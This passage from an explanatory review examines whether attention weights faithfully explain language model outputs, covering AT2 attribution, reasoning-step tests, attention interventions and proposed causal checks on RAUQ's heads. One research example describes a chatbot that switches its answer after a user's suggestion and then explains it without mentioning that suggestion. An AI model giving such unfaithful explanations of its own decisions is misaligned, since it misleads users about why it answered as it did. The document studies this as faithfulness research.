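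| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights clearly aren't arbitrary, since they pick out words that are useful for the task. But this doesn't show that the original network based its decisions on those words, because a word that is informative to one network can be redundant in another. The comparison on diabetes is also somewhat unfair, since the network trained to differ scored an F1 of only 0.690 there, compared with 0.775 for the original.

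*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) also questions the method, arguing that a network trained to copy another's predictions must copy its mistakes too, which pushes it towards similar attention. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the method on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but could not produce different attention patterns. Attention may be harder to replace in those tasks, but a failed search doesn't prove that no alternative exists.

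Both sides of the dispute were partly right. Attention weights in these networks contain information about which words matter, but a heavily weighted word did not necessarily cause a particular decision. None of the 2019 experiments involved a large language model, where many layers and heads make a single attention map even harder to interpret.

### Learned attribution in large language models

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use deletions to learn which heads to trust. Their method, AT2, scores each part s of the prompt as

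score(s) = Σₕ θₕ · Aₕ(s)

where Aₕ(s) is the attention that head h gives to that part, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The coefficient θₕ says how far to rely on the head.

Suppose one attention head gives sentence A a weight of 0.6 and sentence B 0.1, while another gives them 0.1 and 0.8. A plain average ranks B higher, at 0.45 to 0.35. If deleting sentences shows that only the first head's weights predict which sentences affect the answer, the two heads might get coefficients of 1 and 0.05. The weighted sum would then rank A higher, at 0.605 to 0.14.

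To learn the coefficients, the researchers hid random halves of the tokens in 2,000 examples, 32 times each, and measured how the probability of the model's original answer changed. This takes 64,000 runs of the model but only has to be done once. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half as long as a single run.

One test of AT2 removed the five highest-scoring parts of the prompt and measured how much the answer's logprob fell. If the probability drops from 0.60 to 0.06, for example, the logprob falls by ln 10, or about 2.3. Another test measured how well the scores predicted the effects of random deletions. On Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 did about as well as methods that make many deletions for every new answer. Plain averaging did poorly on Phi-3.5-mini.

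In one example, a football report mentions field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards, and Phi-3.5-mini correctly answered that the kicker's shortest field goal was 21 yards. One head attended to the three distances, while others attended to seemingly unrelated words. A plain average of all the heads gave the highest score to an apparently arbitrary word, but AT2 gave high scores to relevant words.

Attention weights can therefore support a faithful explanation in a large language model, if "faithful" means that the scores predict the effects of deletions. But the evidence for this comes from the deletions themselves, which are also needed to find out which heads to trust. Hiding half of a prompt at random also produces inputs unlike those in ordinary training, so AT2 may not meet the second condition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

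*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to a model that reasons about images. Its method uses the attention of each head to predict the effect of hiding part of an image. The method learned only from cases in which the model's final answer was correct, so its maps may be less reliable for wrong answers, which users most need explained.

### Causal tests on written reasoning steps

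Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 to find which reasoning sentences influenced the final answer of DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, and the method again did about as well as those that need many deletions.

A map of the final answer's attention can miss an early step that affects the answer only through later ones. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) addresses this with graphs of influence. To test them, the study deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured how fast the probability of the original output fell. The graphs beat the five attribution methods they build on in all 40 comparisons on two datasets and in all 40 on mathematics. These counts don't show how large the improvements were.

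*Breaking the Chain* (2026) edits reasoning steps instead of deleting them, using tasks in which the steps fully determine the right decision. For example, a model might mark a student's answer on three items, giving 1, 1 and 0, and then report a total of 2. If a researcher changes the second mark to 0, the total should become 1. A model that still reports 2 did not base its total on the edited marks.

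*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) tests the explanations models give in words. It edits one thing in the prompt, then checks whether the model's decision changes and whether its explanation mentions the edit. Suppose the tenant adds "I think it was Mackenzie King", and the chatbot switches from Meighen to King. A faithful explanation would mention the tenant's suggestion, not just facts about Canadian history.

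Neither test uses attention, but researchers could use both to check an attention map. If changing a step or phrase alters the answer, a faithful map should give that step or phrase a high score.

### Changing the attention itself

Deleting or editing words changes the model's input as well as its attention, so a more direct test changes the attention weights and keeps the words the same. In the experiments on Llama 2 translations that drifted from their source, increasing attention to the source reduced hallucinations. Tambon and colleagues also change attention weights in their test for coding prompts, because they consider it unreliable to interpret individual attention scores directly.

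Dangal and Shakya increased attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation, which they thought might help models carry context forward. They added a constant to the attention scores of these tokens in every head and layer. At the strongest setting, attention to them rose by 16 to 24 percent, although the researchers verified this only at a distance of five tokens. The change did not significantly improve GPT-2 or Llama 3.2 1B. It helped OPT-1.3B at short distances but hurt it at longer ones. It seemed to harm Llama 3.2 3B, but that result is from only two runs.

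The paper concludes that average attention mostly describes a model's computation and does not drive it. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because it is unclear whether it measured the models' predictions at all. The paper reports the effects as changes in "degradation", which it defines as the decline in attention with distance.

Another of their experiments tested whether models could retrieve the right name from four similar facts. They report that the decline in attention did not predict success, but their figures at a distance of 80 tokens suggest that it did.

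| Model | Decline in attention | Right name ranked above the other three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89.7% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 84.0% |

The models whose attention declined less retrieved more names. The comparison covers only three models, which also differ in size and design, so it can't establish a trend. But it doesn't support the claim that how much attention declines is unrelated to how many names a model retrieves.

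### Predicting errors without explaining them

Ranking outputs, which is all a confidence score has to do, is a different task from identifying what caused a particular output, so a method that does one well may not do the other well.

Suppose a model answers 500 questions about famous people with 90 percent accuracy and 500 about obscure people with 40 percent accuracy. One attention head gives the name a weight of 0.6 if the person is famous and 0.2 if not, whether the answer is right or wrong. Used as a confidence score, this weight has an AUROC of 0.77. Yet raising it to 0.6 for every obscure name might not change any answers. Fame would then account for both the weight and the accuracy. This is a concern for SAT Probe, whose attention weights also predicted a basketball player's popularity.

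Conversely, a faithful map can be useless for ranking. In the football example, a faithful map might highlight 27, 21 and 25 because the model compared all three. If the model had wrongly answered 25, the map could look the same. A score based on such maps would have an AUROC of 0.5, but a reader could still use the map to look up the three distances and see that 21 is the smallest.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that finding the text that influenced a statement is a different task from finding text that supports it. If an encyclopedia article names the wrong prime minister and the model copies the name, a faithful map will point to the sentence containing the error.

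### What would show that RAUQ's heads affect the answer

RAUQ's published tests show how well it ranks outputs. The proposed explanation, which goes beyond those results, is that a drop in the selected heads' attention to the preceding token reflects a shift away from the immediate context, and that this shift leads to errors. A difficult question could instead cause both the drop in attention and the error.

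Comparing correct and wrong answers to the same question would remove much of this problem, because the difficulty of the question is the same each time. A lower attention weight in the wrong answers would then need another explanation, although it could still be a result of the error rather than its cause.

Only changing the weight can settle that. Take the question about what Henry VIII is holding, where one head's attention to the preceding token dropped as Llama 3.1 8B wrote "falcon". A researcher could restore the weight just before that word and see whether "gloves" becomes more likely. To raise the weight from 0.1 to 0.6, the researcher would add

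ln(0.6 / 0.4) − ln(0.1 / 0.9) = 0.41 + 2.20 ≈ 2.60

to the head's score for the preceding token before the softmax. The opposite test would lower the weight in correct answers and count how many became wrong.

Changing any head might disturb the output, so the experiment needs controls. The researcher should make equally large changes to heads that RAUQ did not select, and shift the selected heads' attention to other tokens. The new weights should stay within each head's normal range on similar words, because unnatural values could cause errors that never occur in ordinary use. The researcher should also measure the preceding token's contribution, including its transformed vector, because if that vector is short, even a large drop in weight removes little information.

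The results would support a causal role if restoring the weight corrected more answers than the control changes did, on questions not used to choose the heads. A rise in the model's confidence alone would not be enough, because the sparse-autoencoder experiments showed that confidence can rise while accuracy falls. If restoring the weight had no effect on accuracy, RAUQ could still rank answers well, but its attention term would correlate with errors without reflecting their cause. A new model might then make the same errors without the same attention pattern.
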